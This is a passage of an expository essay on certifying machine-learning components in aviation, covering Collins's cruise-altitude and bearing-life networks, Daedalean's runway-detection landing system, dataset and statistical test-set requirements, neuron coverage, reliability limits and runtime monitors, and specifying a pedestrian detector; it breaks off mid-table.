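The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel changes during a flight, mainly with the aircraft's weight and the wind. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function shows the pilot the best altitude. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes it as a compact neural network that replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Like ACAS Xu, it uses machine learning only to save computing resources. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

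Collins deliberately chose a function of low criticality. Its level D classification is reasonable mainly because following a bad suggestion, such as an altitude 2,000 feet too low, would waste some fuel and perhaps require a change of flight plan. The same argument would not work for a collision warning, where bad advice could kill people before the pilot had time to question it. Bezzecchi and colleagues justify the classification by saying that the network only makes recommendations and the pilot always decides. That can't be the whole reason, because a pilot will catch only advice that looks wrong, and such an altitude may look fine.

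Cofer says level D treats software as a black box. Tests must show that the software meets its requirements, but the developer has to show very little about the implementation and nothing about unintended functions. Structural coverage becomes an objective only at level C. Level D therefore omits most of the checks that machine learning disrupts.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that, under the agreement, the network had to meet the same assurance requirements as ordinary software, even though it was only one component of a larger program. Collins could not argue that the network deserved a lower level than the function it serves. But this condition is much easier to meet at level D than at level A, where the requirements would include objectives that nobody knows how to meet for a neural network.

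### What Collins submitted

Collins began with a white paper for the FAA. It described the network's architecture and operational design domain, the datasets and how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices. It also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the criteria the advisory function has to meet.

Cofer's 2023 slides contain a similar list. For a level D network, he suggested supplementing the usual evidence with the operational design domain, the training and verification datasets, and the basic architecture. The FAA thus seems to have accepted roughly the evidence Collins had in mind.

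The heavier algorithm makes the function unusually easy to specify and test. A hypothetical requirement might be that following the network's suggestion never burns over 1 per cent more fuel than following the algorithm's. Testers can pick any weight, wind and temperature in the operational design domain, run both programs on the ground and compare the results, without needing an expert to label examples. The algorithm may be too slow for the aircraft's computer, but that hardly matters in a laboratory.

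One of the techniques on Cofer's list of tools also covers the inputs between the tested ones, by calculating how steeply the network's output can change. In a simplified case with only one input, the aircraft's weight, let n(x) be the network's altitude for weight x and a(x) the algorithm's. Suppose that:

- at every tested weight, the two differ by at most e feet;
- the tested weights are h tonnes apart;
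- n changes by at most L feet per tonne, and a by at most K.

Any weight is then within h/2 of a tested one, so between the tests

|n(x) − a(x)| ≤ e + (L + K) · h/2.

With e = 100 feet, L = K = 300 feet per tonne and a test every half tonne, the difference cannot exceed 100 + 600 × 0.25 = 250 feet at any weight in the range. This guarantee fails wherever the algorithm's answer jumps, for example from one permitted flight level to the next. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins method with a similar aim, which bounds a model's error on unseen inputs with mathematical certainty instead of statistical confidence. Level D is unlikely to require such a proof, but higher levels might.

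### From agreement to approval

The FAA uses issue papers to settle, case by case, how an applicant can comply when existing guidance does not fully cover a design. The approved issue paper for Recommended Cruise Level (SP06883WI-Q) records an agreed means of compliance for the neural-network version of the function. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

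A means of compliance states what evidence the authority will accept. The applicant must then produce that evidence for a finished product, and the FAA must find it sufficient before authorising the equipment. Installing the equipment in an aircraft requires further approval. Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, gives the same order in its timeline. The FAA's issue paper and EASA's equivalent, a certification review item, come before the certification of any specific application.

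Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project showed new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. That goes too far, since they report an agreement, not a certificate for the product. The agreement does show that an authority was willing to say in advance what it would accept for a neural network, which is progress. The account also comes from the applicant's side, because Cofer works for Collins.

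The agreement also has limited value as a precedent, because an issue paper covers a particular project and a company with a different network would have to negotiate its own. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the authorities to publish more detailed issue papers and review items for common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect. This would also improve auditability. The FAA could examine what Collins submitted, but other developers have to rely largely on conference talks and papers to learn what satisfied the agency.

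In 2024, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. EASA has since handled early applications from several manufacturers and suppliers through special conditions and certification review items. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA planned to start with components below levels A and B, so these approvals would not cover the most critical functions. In a 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov still asked whether aircraft could gain the benefits of machine learning without becoming less safe, and said the industry's certification standard was under development.

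### Requirements for a bearing's remaining life

Collins's second network estimates remaining useful life, which is how much longer a component will work. Airlines can use these estimates to replace parts based on their condition instead of on a fixed schedule. Collins and EASA examined the network in a joint project called ForMuLA, which they completed in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the network as an estimator for mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground.

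The network takes a time window of sensor measurements and outputs a single number. It is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at many positions in its input. Collins also released three versions for the neural-network verification competition. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), they have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, so the largest has more than 90 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

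No algorithm gives the correct remaining life for every set of readings. Engineers do know how a sensible estimate should behave, though, and the Collins researchers turned this knowledge into three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Meaning | Counterexample a solver looks for | Range in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Small changes in the readings change the estimate only a little | Slightly altered readings with a very different estimate | 2 to 16 readings, each altered by 5 to 40 per cent |
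| Monotonicity | Signs of worsening damage do not lengthen the estimated life | A worse sequence of readings with a longer estimate | Shifts of 5 to 20 per cent |
| If-then | Readings in given ranges produce an estimate in an expected range | Readings in those ranges with an estimate outside it | Several widths of range |

Stability is an example of a requirement that a solver can check. Let x̂ be one recorded set of readings and f(x̂) the network's estimate for it. The requirement is that |f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ ε for every x that differs from x̂ by at most δ in the chosen readings and not at all in the others. Running the network once gives f(x̂), say 400 hours. If ε is 20 hours, the solver searches within these limits for an x with an estimate above 420 hours, and then for one below 380. If neither exists, the requirement holds around that record. All these conditions are linear, so tools like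 those that analysed ACAS Xu can handle them.

Monotonicity has a physical basis, since bearing wear does not reverse itself. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) apply monotonicity to an indicator's whole sequence of values in the time window. A single high vibration reading might be noise, but a rising sequence suggests damage.

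Comparing shifted readings with one fixed record is a weaker test than checking full monotonicity, which requires f(x′) ≤ f(x) for every pair of histories in which x′ is worse than x. Checking this property means analysing two runs of the same network at once. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's original file format could not express such requirements. A new version, released in 2026, allows several networks in one requirement.

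Designers can also build monotonicity into a model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) does this for jet engines by calculating damage as a cumulative sum. The paper doesn't report running a solver and makes no claim about certification, but it shows that designers can choose a model whose properties are easier to prove.

### Proofs around recorded bearings

A requirement such as stability should hold for all possible readings. Solvers can't yet prove that for a network of this kind, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each global requirement with many local ones, each centred on a record from the test dataset. Suppose two records have vibration levels of 2.0 and 3.0, and the solver proves stability within 10 per cent of each. The proofs cover levels from 1.8 to 2.2 and from 2.7 to 3.3, but the network could still behave erratically at 2.5.

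The gaps grow quickly with more inputs. If 16 readings vary and each proof covers a tenth of the range of each reading, one proof covers 10⁻¹⁶ of all combinations. A million such proofs, one for each record, would cover at most one ten-billionth. The practical gap is smaller, because most combinations never occur in a real bearing, whose readings tend to rise and fall together. Cofer's list of tools includes a way to test only the region where real data lie, but someone still has to show that the records represent that region well. Kirov and colleagues left to future work both the evidence for the step from local to global requirements and the limits on the error that step introduces.

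The local checks combined two methods, abstract interpretation (a family of techniques that includes interval arithmetic) and simulation. If abstract interpretation calculates a range too wide for a proof, simulation can search for an actual violation. Finding one shows that the requirement is false, but if simulation finds none, the requirement remains unproved and is supported only by test evidence.

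Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA says the project gave concrete evidence of how formal methods can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need more development to handle larger models. Its summary gives no count of proofs or time-outs. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite ForMuLA as a concrete example of formal methods serving as a means of compliance, but ForMuLA was a research project and EASA did not approve a product as part of it.

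The proofs do not cover the most important requirement, that the estimate be close to the bearing's true remaining life. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, call stability and monotonicity "non-functional requirements". An estimator that gave "500 hours" for every bearing would meet both but be useless. The if-then requirements could expose it, but only for the ranges they specify.

The estimator's accuracy has to be tested on bearings whose true remaining life is known, which normally means bearings that have been run to failure. ForMuLA also used statistical methods to assess whether the dataset was good enough. The project therefore proved some aspects of the estimator's behaviour and measured the rest.

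Kirov and Rollini published trained networks, examples of the requirements, test data and the procedure for generating more requirements, so anyone with a suitable solver can repeat the checks or try other records. Their list of materials does not mention the training data, however, so an auditor could not use that data to investigate why a network behaves as it does.

### How far the two cases carry over

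Cofer proposed two places to start with machine learning in aviation. One is low-criticality functions, where the authority needs little evidence about the software's internals. The other is low-complexity networks, which he thought could be acceptable even at level A if the developers followed a full learning-assurance process and justified the absence of unintended behaviour. Recommended Cruise Level tested the first. A level C function would already need structural coverage or an agreed substitute, and the FAA's agreement does not have to provide such a substitute.

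Cofer used "low complexity" to mean a small number of sensor inputs, each a single number with a known minimum and maximum. Developers could then test densely across the whole domain and use limits on how steeply the output can change to cover the gaps between tests. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 values per input, three inputs require 8,000 tests and six require 64 million. Two hundred inputs would require about 10²⁶⁰, far more than any computer could run.

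The bearing estimator is not simple in this sense. The competition's description calls its input space highly multi-dimensional, and some of its requirements let up to 200 inputs vary. Verifying it was tractable because many of the checks were local. Local checks should also work for other networks that take long series of measurements as input, but they will leave the same gaps between the recorded cases.

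Both functions could also be checked against something independent of the network. The altitude algorithm gives an answer for every input, but the physics of wear gives only the direction in which the bearing estimate should change. Fuel measurement, another application on Cofer's list, would probably resemble the altitude function, since engineers can calculate the amount of fuel from sensor readings and the tank's shape. A monitor for another wearing part would resemble the bearing estimator, unless repairs or changing loads made its readings improve for a while. Monotonicity might then be the wrong requirement.

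The competition's description suggests that an estimator of remaining life could also inform pilots during flight. The proofs would remain valid, but a wrong estimate could cause different harm, so the network might need a higher assurance level. Even on the ground, airlines can currently rely on health monitoring only to replace maintenance tasks that do not affect safety, and the rules for assuring the underlying analysis are still being written, according to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*.

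Camera-based functions lack most of these advantages. Cofer considers perception a strength of machine learning but the hardest kind of function to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to write. One image classifier in the 2022 competition had 13.6 million neurons, nearly 500 times as many as the largest bearing network. Its requirements concerned only whether changing some of an image's 150,528 pixel values could change the classification. Engineers have no equivalent of the physics of wear from which to work out how the output should change when a pixel gets brighter.

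## A camera system that finds the runway

In clear weather a pilot can judge from the shape of the runway ahead whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. A camera and a neural network can do the same. But no table or law of physics gives the right answer for every possible picture, so developers have to check the network's output against labelled images, and most of the evidence about the network is statistical.

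EASA and Daedalean studied a landing system of this sort from July 2019 to March 2020, in a project called CoDANN. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists among the project's results an outline of a development process for learned components and a way to account for neural networks in a safety assessment. The follow-up project, CoDANN II, ended in 2021 and used the detection of other aircraft as its example. Daedalean worked on landing again with the FAA, and *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes that system in detail.

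### From picture to position

The camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second. One neural network detects the runway, and conventional software tracks it from frame to frame. The software then cuts out the area around the runway, shrinks it to 128 × 128 pixels and passes it to a second network, the runway extractor. This network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its two sides. It also estimates how uncertain those numbers are. A fixed formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, and a filter smooths the result over time.

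The developers decided against having the network locate the runway's four corners because trees can hide a corner, and because a small error in one corner causes a large error in the calculated altitude.

A single picture cannot show scale, since a runway 30 metres wide looks the same from one kilometre as a runway twice as wide and twice as long does from two kilometres. The system therefore looks up the runway's width in a database. On a test flight in Florida in March 2021, the stored width was slightly wrong, and the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and altitude. So the system can give wrong guidance even when the network meets its requirements.

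Balduzzi and colleagues consider two uses. If the system only shows guidance to a pilot, the guidance function gets level C. If it steers an aircraft without a pilot, the function gets level A, because undetected wrong guidance could lead the aircraft into the ground.

### The operating domain in numbers

*LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a runway dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), has a similar operational design domain, defined by six geometric limits and a few conditions on the runway and the weather.

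| Condition | Daedalean's system | LARD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.5° to 8° | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 5° | Up to 4° |
| Heading relative to the runway | Up to 30° | Up to 10° |
| Pitch | Up to 20° | Level to 8° nose-down |
| Roll | Up to 30° | Up to 10° |
| Light | Daytime, sun more than 5° above the horizon | Clear daylight |
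| Weather | Visibility of at least 4 km | No clouds or precipitation |
| Runway | Hard surface, clear markings, listed in the database | Striped threshold, fully visible, no second runway that the aircraft could be approaching |

Angular limits on sideways deviation need exact definitions, because similar angles can describe very different domains. Daedalean measures the angle from a point two kilometres beyond the start of the runway, while LARD measures it from a point 300 metres beyond. At 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, Daedalean's 5° limit allows the aircraft to be about 224 metres off the centreline, and LARD's 4° limit allows about 60 metres.

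Some conditions are easier to check than others. Anyone can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and place, but Daedalean also requires the runway to be "fairly maintained", which two inspectors might judge differently.

### From requirements to images

Balduzzi and colleagues sort their sample requirements into three groups. Some are ordinary software requirements, such as that the network must produce a result in under 5 milliseconds. Others determine the form of the output. The rest determine which images the developers must collect. For instance, the requirement to identify runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away means the dataset needs images from that whole range.

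The last group also includes limits on the images themselves: brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5. A program can easily check every file against these limits, but it is difficult to show that they correspond to the conditions outside the aircraft. For example, an image of a runway in haze could have the same average brightness as one in sunshine. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, discuss translating weather into contrast and brightness, and say that developers need to justify each translation.

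Following the draft aviation standard for learned components, Cappi and colleagues set four requirements for the dataset:

- Source suitability: the source of the images is appropriate for the purpose. Synthetic images, for example, must resemble what the camera will see.
- Completeness: the images cover the operational design domain.
- Representativeness: the images cover the full range of every parameter, and each parameter has the specified distribution.
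- Accuracy: the labels are correct and unambiguous.

A dataset with the same number of images at every descent angle could be complete, but it would not be representative if most real approaches are at about 3°. A representative dataset, however, contains few examples of rare and dangerous situations, so it can be incomplete.

Daedalean's data show how hard it is to collect a complete dataset. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each position parameter into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 boxes, and found images in about 700. Many of the empty boxes represent approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as steep ones far to one side. The dataset also lacked desert backgrounds, runways wider than 50 metres and enough bad weather, and Balduzzi and colleagues say it is not complete enough. Including the aircraft's orientation would add three parameters and raise the number of boxes to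 a million, of which the project's roughly 200,000 real images could fill at most about a fifth.

The records behind the images are much better. Daedalean keeps every recording, set of labels, dataset and trained model in a store that allows no changes or deletions. Each item carries a digital fingerprint of its contents and the fingerprints of the items it came from, so an auditor can trace a trained network back to the original flights. One team labels the images and another inspects a random sample. The inspectors may accept or reject a batch but not correct it. This makes the data easy to audit. The records resemble the traceability of conventional software, except that the links lead only to images and don't show what any parameter is for.

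### What an open dataset adds

Ducoffe and colleagues note that Daedalean disclosed neither its networks nor its training data. Their dataset, LARD, lets outsiders examine a domain and the images meant to represent it. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, made with Google Earth Studio. The test images include 2,221 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 frames from videos of real landings. Software calculates the labels of the synthetic images from the known coordinates of the runway's corners, so measuring a runway once is enough to label any number of synthetic images of it.

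*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), an outside study, compared 12,212 of the training images with LARD's own geometric limits and found only 7,868, or 64 per cent, inside them, probably because the generator added unbounded random noise to each parameter. A reviewer who read only the dataset's description would have missed the discrepancy.

LARD also shows how available data can shape a specification. Google Earth Studio could not simulate bad weather, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the domain to clear daylight. This restriction is legitimate if the finished system switches off in cloud, but it makes the system less useful. They later added a flight simulator that can produce other weather. They did not determine whether synthetic images are close enough to real ones, and left that to future work.

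Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 images from five image generators for the successor dataset, *LARD 2.0*. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources. If a network can fail when only the simulator changes, good results in simulation are weak evidence that it will work with a real camera. Training on all five sources gave the best average results.

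The same researchers tested a detector trained only on runways inside the domain on 8,178 runways slightly outside it. The detector still found more than half of them. This is useful if the aircraft strays a little, but it also means that a network can keep detecting runways outside its domain, so some other part of the system has to enforce the limits.

### What a test set can prove

Suppose the developers have frozen a network and want to know how often it is wrong. They first need a definition of "wrong", say a descent angle that is off by more than 0.3°. Let r be the unknown error rate over all images the system will meet, and r̂ the error rate on n test images. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

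Pr(|r̂ − r| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

To prove this, let Xᵢ be 1 if the network is wrong on image i and 0 otherwise, and let S be the sum of the differences Xᵢ − r.

1. For any positive number λ, Pr(S ≥ nε) is at most exp(−λnε) times the average value of exp(λS). This is Markov's inequality.
2. If the images are independent, the average of exp(λS) is the product of n separate averages, one for each image.
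3. Each of these averages is at most exp(λ²/8), because Xᵢ always lies between 0 and 1.
4. The whole bound is therefore exp(−λnε + nλ²/8). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).
5. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the bound.

If the developers accept a probability δ of being misled, they set 2·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

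For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 images. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the same test set would be large enough for a network of any size. However, a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many images.

The formula applies to one network that the developers chose before looking at the test results. If they test 100 networks and keep the best, they may pick the luckiest. To cover all 100 at once, they have to replace δ with δ/100, which raises the number to about 41,500. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the developers used the test set, and can't work this out from the final error rate.

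Daedalean set aside recordings for a test set but never labelled them, since the system was still in development. Balduzzi and colleagues instead calculated what a million test images would guarantee if the network did as well on them as on the validation images, which the developers had used to compare models. They excluded one runway because the network's errors there were biased, probably for lack of training data. The result illustrates a method and is not evidence that the network is accurate. They estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 people could label them in about six weeks.

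### Why a million frames are not a million tests

Step 2 of the proof fails for video because consecutive frames are almost identical. If glare causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the runway extractor's errors stay correlated and found an average of about three seconds. At six frames per second, 18 consecutive frames then carry roughly as much information as one independent image. Matching 18,400 independent images therefore takes about 330,000 frames, or 15 hours of approaches.

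Even frames from different days are related if they show the same runway. Suppose a test set has m images of each runway, and errors on the same runway have a correlation of ρ. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the equivalent number of independent images as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

LARD's 2,221 synthetic test images show 79 runways, with about 28 images of each. If ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about 600 independent images. Adding more images of the same runways would help little, because their worth could never exceed 79/0.1 = 790 independent images. Developers who want to know how a network does on new runways need test images of more runways. Ducoffe and colleagues limited the training set to a few hundred images per runway, partly because thousands would be too similar. The later version of LARD also assigns whole airports to either training or testing, so that no test runway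 appears in the training data.

The guarantee also depends on the mix of conditions. A network might always be right in clear air and always wrong in haze. If 1 per cent of the test images are hazy, its error rate will be about 1 per cent, and a larger test set with the same mix will only make that estimate more precise. At an airport with haze on 30 days out of 100, the error rate would be 30 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but only for the mix of conditions in the test set.

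The Florida flights included conditions that a dataset might easily omit. FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could still see a runway that the system did not detect. During one cruise between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. On two approaches to an airport that was not in the training data, it detected more than one runway, could not identify the right one and gave no guidance.

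### Bounds based on the model's complexity

Vidot and colleagues describe statistical guarantees that require a margin for the model's complexity but no separate test set. The margin is necessary because a very flexible model can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones.

The simplest version treats training as a choice among K possible networks and applies Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once. The margin is then

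ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

A network with W parameters of 32 bits each can take at most 2^(32W) forms, so ln K is about 22W. For the overspeed network, with 41 parameters and 8,000 training examples, the margin is 24 percentage points, which is already too loose to be useful. Daedalean's runway extractor combines four networks with about 2.25 million parameters each. For one of these networks and 200,000 independent images, the margin would be about 1,100 percentage points. The calculation is correct, but it gives no information about the network because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

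More refined methods use the fact that training doesn't explore all those possibilities, for example by showing that the finished network can be compressed. The accuracy they guarantee is still far below the accuracy measured in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound for the image collection ImageNet that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5 per cent for a network that achieved 65 per cent on validation images. They recommend basing the guarantee on separate evaluation data and using complexity bounds mainly to warn of overfitting.

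Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out EASA's *MLEAP* project (Machine Learning Application Approval), which finished in 2024. They tried several such bounds on speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The researchers also warn that some complexity measures are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network with a better score may do worse on new data.

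The project's results on data were also mixed. The project identified more than fifteen factors that influence how complete and representative a dataset is, but none of the tools it tested could isolate even some of them. The tools helped experts structure their assessment, but the experts still had to make the judgement.

### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage is uninformative for a neural network because nearly every image runs the same code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. They hoped that an inactive neuron, like an unvisited branch, would indicate untested behaviour. A few inputs that ran all of a network's code often activated only a minority of its neurons, so neuron coverage could at least distinguish between test sets.

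The analogy is weak because a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. The overspeed network has three input variables, so its eight hidden neurons can be on or off in up to 93 combinations, and the network uses a different linear formula in each. Two test cases might be enough to activate all eight neurons, which would achieve full neuron coverage but could leave 91 combinations untested. Researchers have proposed finer measures, including one modelled on the modified condition/decision coverage required at level A, but even one test in every combination would not show that the formulas are right.

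Experiments with neuron coverage are also discouraging. Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), took algorithms that alter images until a network makes a mistake and added a reward for activating more neurons. The new tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards particular answers. That year, Yan and colleagues found that coverage-guided methods uncovered fewer defects than methods that search directly for errors. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with a larger network and sharper images.

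The coverage-guided methods are worth using as an additional source of tests because they may find some defects that the direct search misses. In both of the last two studies, retraining a network on the errors from the direct search did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided methods had found. But certification uses coverage to show that testing has been sufficient, and a high coverage figure is poor evidence of that.

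### Failures too rare to observe

An error rate of 1 per cent per image is far above the limit in aviation for catastrophic failures, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a team needs T = ln(20)/10⁻⁹, or about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand would take about 340 years. The 46 hours needed for a million images, even without a failure, would only show with the same confidence that the rate is below about one failure in 15 hours.

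Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. Butler and Finelli also examined possible ways around it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to run several independently written versions and compare their answers. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if even one in a thousand of the first version's failures also affects the second, the joint rate rises to once in 100 million hours. Showing by experiment that such coincidences are rare enough takes as much testing as before.

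This objection applies strongly to the runway extractor. Its four networks have the same design and training data, so a type of runway missing from that data is missing for all four. They differ only in their random starting values. Balduzzi and colleagues use disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty, but they say that a full assessment would have to justify the assumption that the networks fail in different ways.

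In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without a failure should give it only about a one-half chance of getting through another t hours. They also concluded that adding evidence from good development practice, earlier products or formal proof could not justify claims as strong as 10⁻⁹.

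Aviation regulators still approve level A software because they rely on strict development rules, not a measured failure rate. Those rules fit a camera network less well, so the 1993 argument is a more serious problem for the network than for the software it first addressed.

### What the rest of the system can do

The usual reply is that the 10⁻⁹ requirement applies to the aircraft function and not to the network alone. Other parts of the system can catch the network's errors or make them harmless.

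Daedalean's tracker stops tracking a runway only after several missed detections in a row. If the detector misses the runway in 10 per cent of frames, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that a tracker that stops after five consecutive misses has a 1.6 per cent probability of losing the runway over five minutes. If it stops only after ten, the probability falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

This improvement depends on misses being independent from one frame to the next, which Balduzzi and colleagues assume for simplicity. They measured correlations of about three seconds, or 18 frames, in the other network's errors. If the detector's misses last as long, a single episode of glare can produce ten in a row, and waiting for ten misses is hardly safer than waiting for five. They say a complete assessment would have to include such correlations.

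A check that uses different information is more promising. Each of Daedalean's two networks has a detector for unfamiliar inputs, though the developers had not finished these detectors in time for the test flights. In later tests, the runway extractor's detector had precision and recall above 96 per cent, but it wrongly rejected some runways that were very near, very far or hard to see. An independent monitor could also compare the position calculated from the camera with data from other sensors. In the hazard assessment for an aircraft without a pilot, wrong guidance is catastrophic if nothing detects it but only minor if something does, because the aircraft can abandon the approach or land by another method.

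Such a monitor makes the testing more manageable. If the network gives wrong guidance once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such case in a million, dangerous guidance occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating the network's rate takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. Demonstrating the monitor's takes about 3 million cases of wrong guidance, all of which it must catch. A simulator could produce that many cases, but they would have to resemble the network's real failures, including those nobody has seen yet. Butler and Finelli's objection therefore still applies unless engineers can explain why the monitor and the network would not fail for the same reason. They can make a better case for a radio altimeter, which does not depend on light, than for a second camera network.

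The monitor must also meet a high standard, since Balduzzi and colleagues assign it level A in the version without a pilot. If it is conventional software, its developers can at least follow DO-178C. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed designs of this kind among other ways to limit the risk from learned components, and concluded that assurance methods and certification processes still need significant advances. The version that only advises a pilot is a more realistic first step because it needs level C, and in clear daylight the pilot can compare the guidance with the runway outside.

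## A pedestrian detector for emergency braking

The requirements for a car that brakes automatically for people on the road must include the word "pedestrian" or a substitute. Delseny and colleagues show that such a requirement is hard to write because each attempt replaces one vague word with another. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead would include them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which is no easier to identify in an image.

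Leaving out wheelchair users is a mistake about what the car should do, and someone could correct it during validation. The word "human" stays vague even when everyone agrees on what the car should do. Delseny and colleagues note that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. The vagueness causes the most trouble where machine learning is most useful, because the gap between the concept in the requirement and the pixels the system receives is widest there.

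Breaking the concept of a pedestrian into parts doesn't help either. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki consider a formal rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, a torso, arms and a head. A computer can process the rule, but it first has to find a leg, and nobody can specify a leg in pixels. They call this the grounding problem.

### Examples as a specification

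People can nearly always recognise a pedestrian, even if they can't define one, so labelled images can record a judgement that nobody can put into words. Delseny and colleagues accept that data may sometimes be the only way to specify a function, so they count the dataset as part of the specification. Tambon and colleagues also include the learning process, since it too determines what the component does.

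As the overspeed warning showed, however, a dataset leaves much unspecified. Salay and Czarnecki would accept a specification in an unconventional language if its meaning is formally defined, so that the set of inputs it describes is clear, and if a program can draw inferences from it. A folder of images alone meets neither condition.

The images also don't show which of their features matter. Suppose every pedestrian in the training images stands upright in sunshine and casts a shadow. The rule "human figure" fits all the labels, but so does "narrow upright object with a shadow", which would make the car brake for posts and ignore people on cloudy days. More images of the same kind would fit both rules. Whoever collects the images has to know beforehand that the detector should ignore shadows, which is a requirement even if nobody has written it down.

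Reviewers also need a written statement of intent to judge whether a dataset is complete, so the dataset can add detail to that statement but can't replace it. Without the statement, a reviewer couldn't tell that a dataset with no wheelchair users was missing anything. Delseny and colleagues say that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, a limit that also affected the runway test images. If developers don't fully know the operational design domain, they have to restrict the model's use.

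### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how far examples fail to determine a model's behavior. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources, and the procedure provides no basis for choosing among them.

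Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β, and the number of days D for which an infected person stays infectious. At first almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people, I, grows according to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 per day both for β = 0.3 and D = 10 and for β = 1.2 and D = 1, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. That is about 30 per cent for the first pair and 1.5 per cent for the second. Forecasters need outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious, to choose between them.

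A neural network has millions of unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting values. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on ordinary tests, then gave them stress tests, which each probe one aspect of behaviour.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
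| Recognising objects in photographs | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
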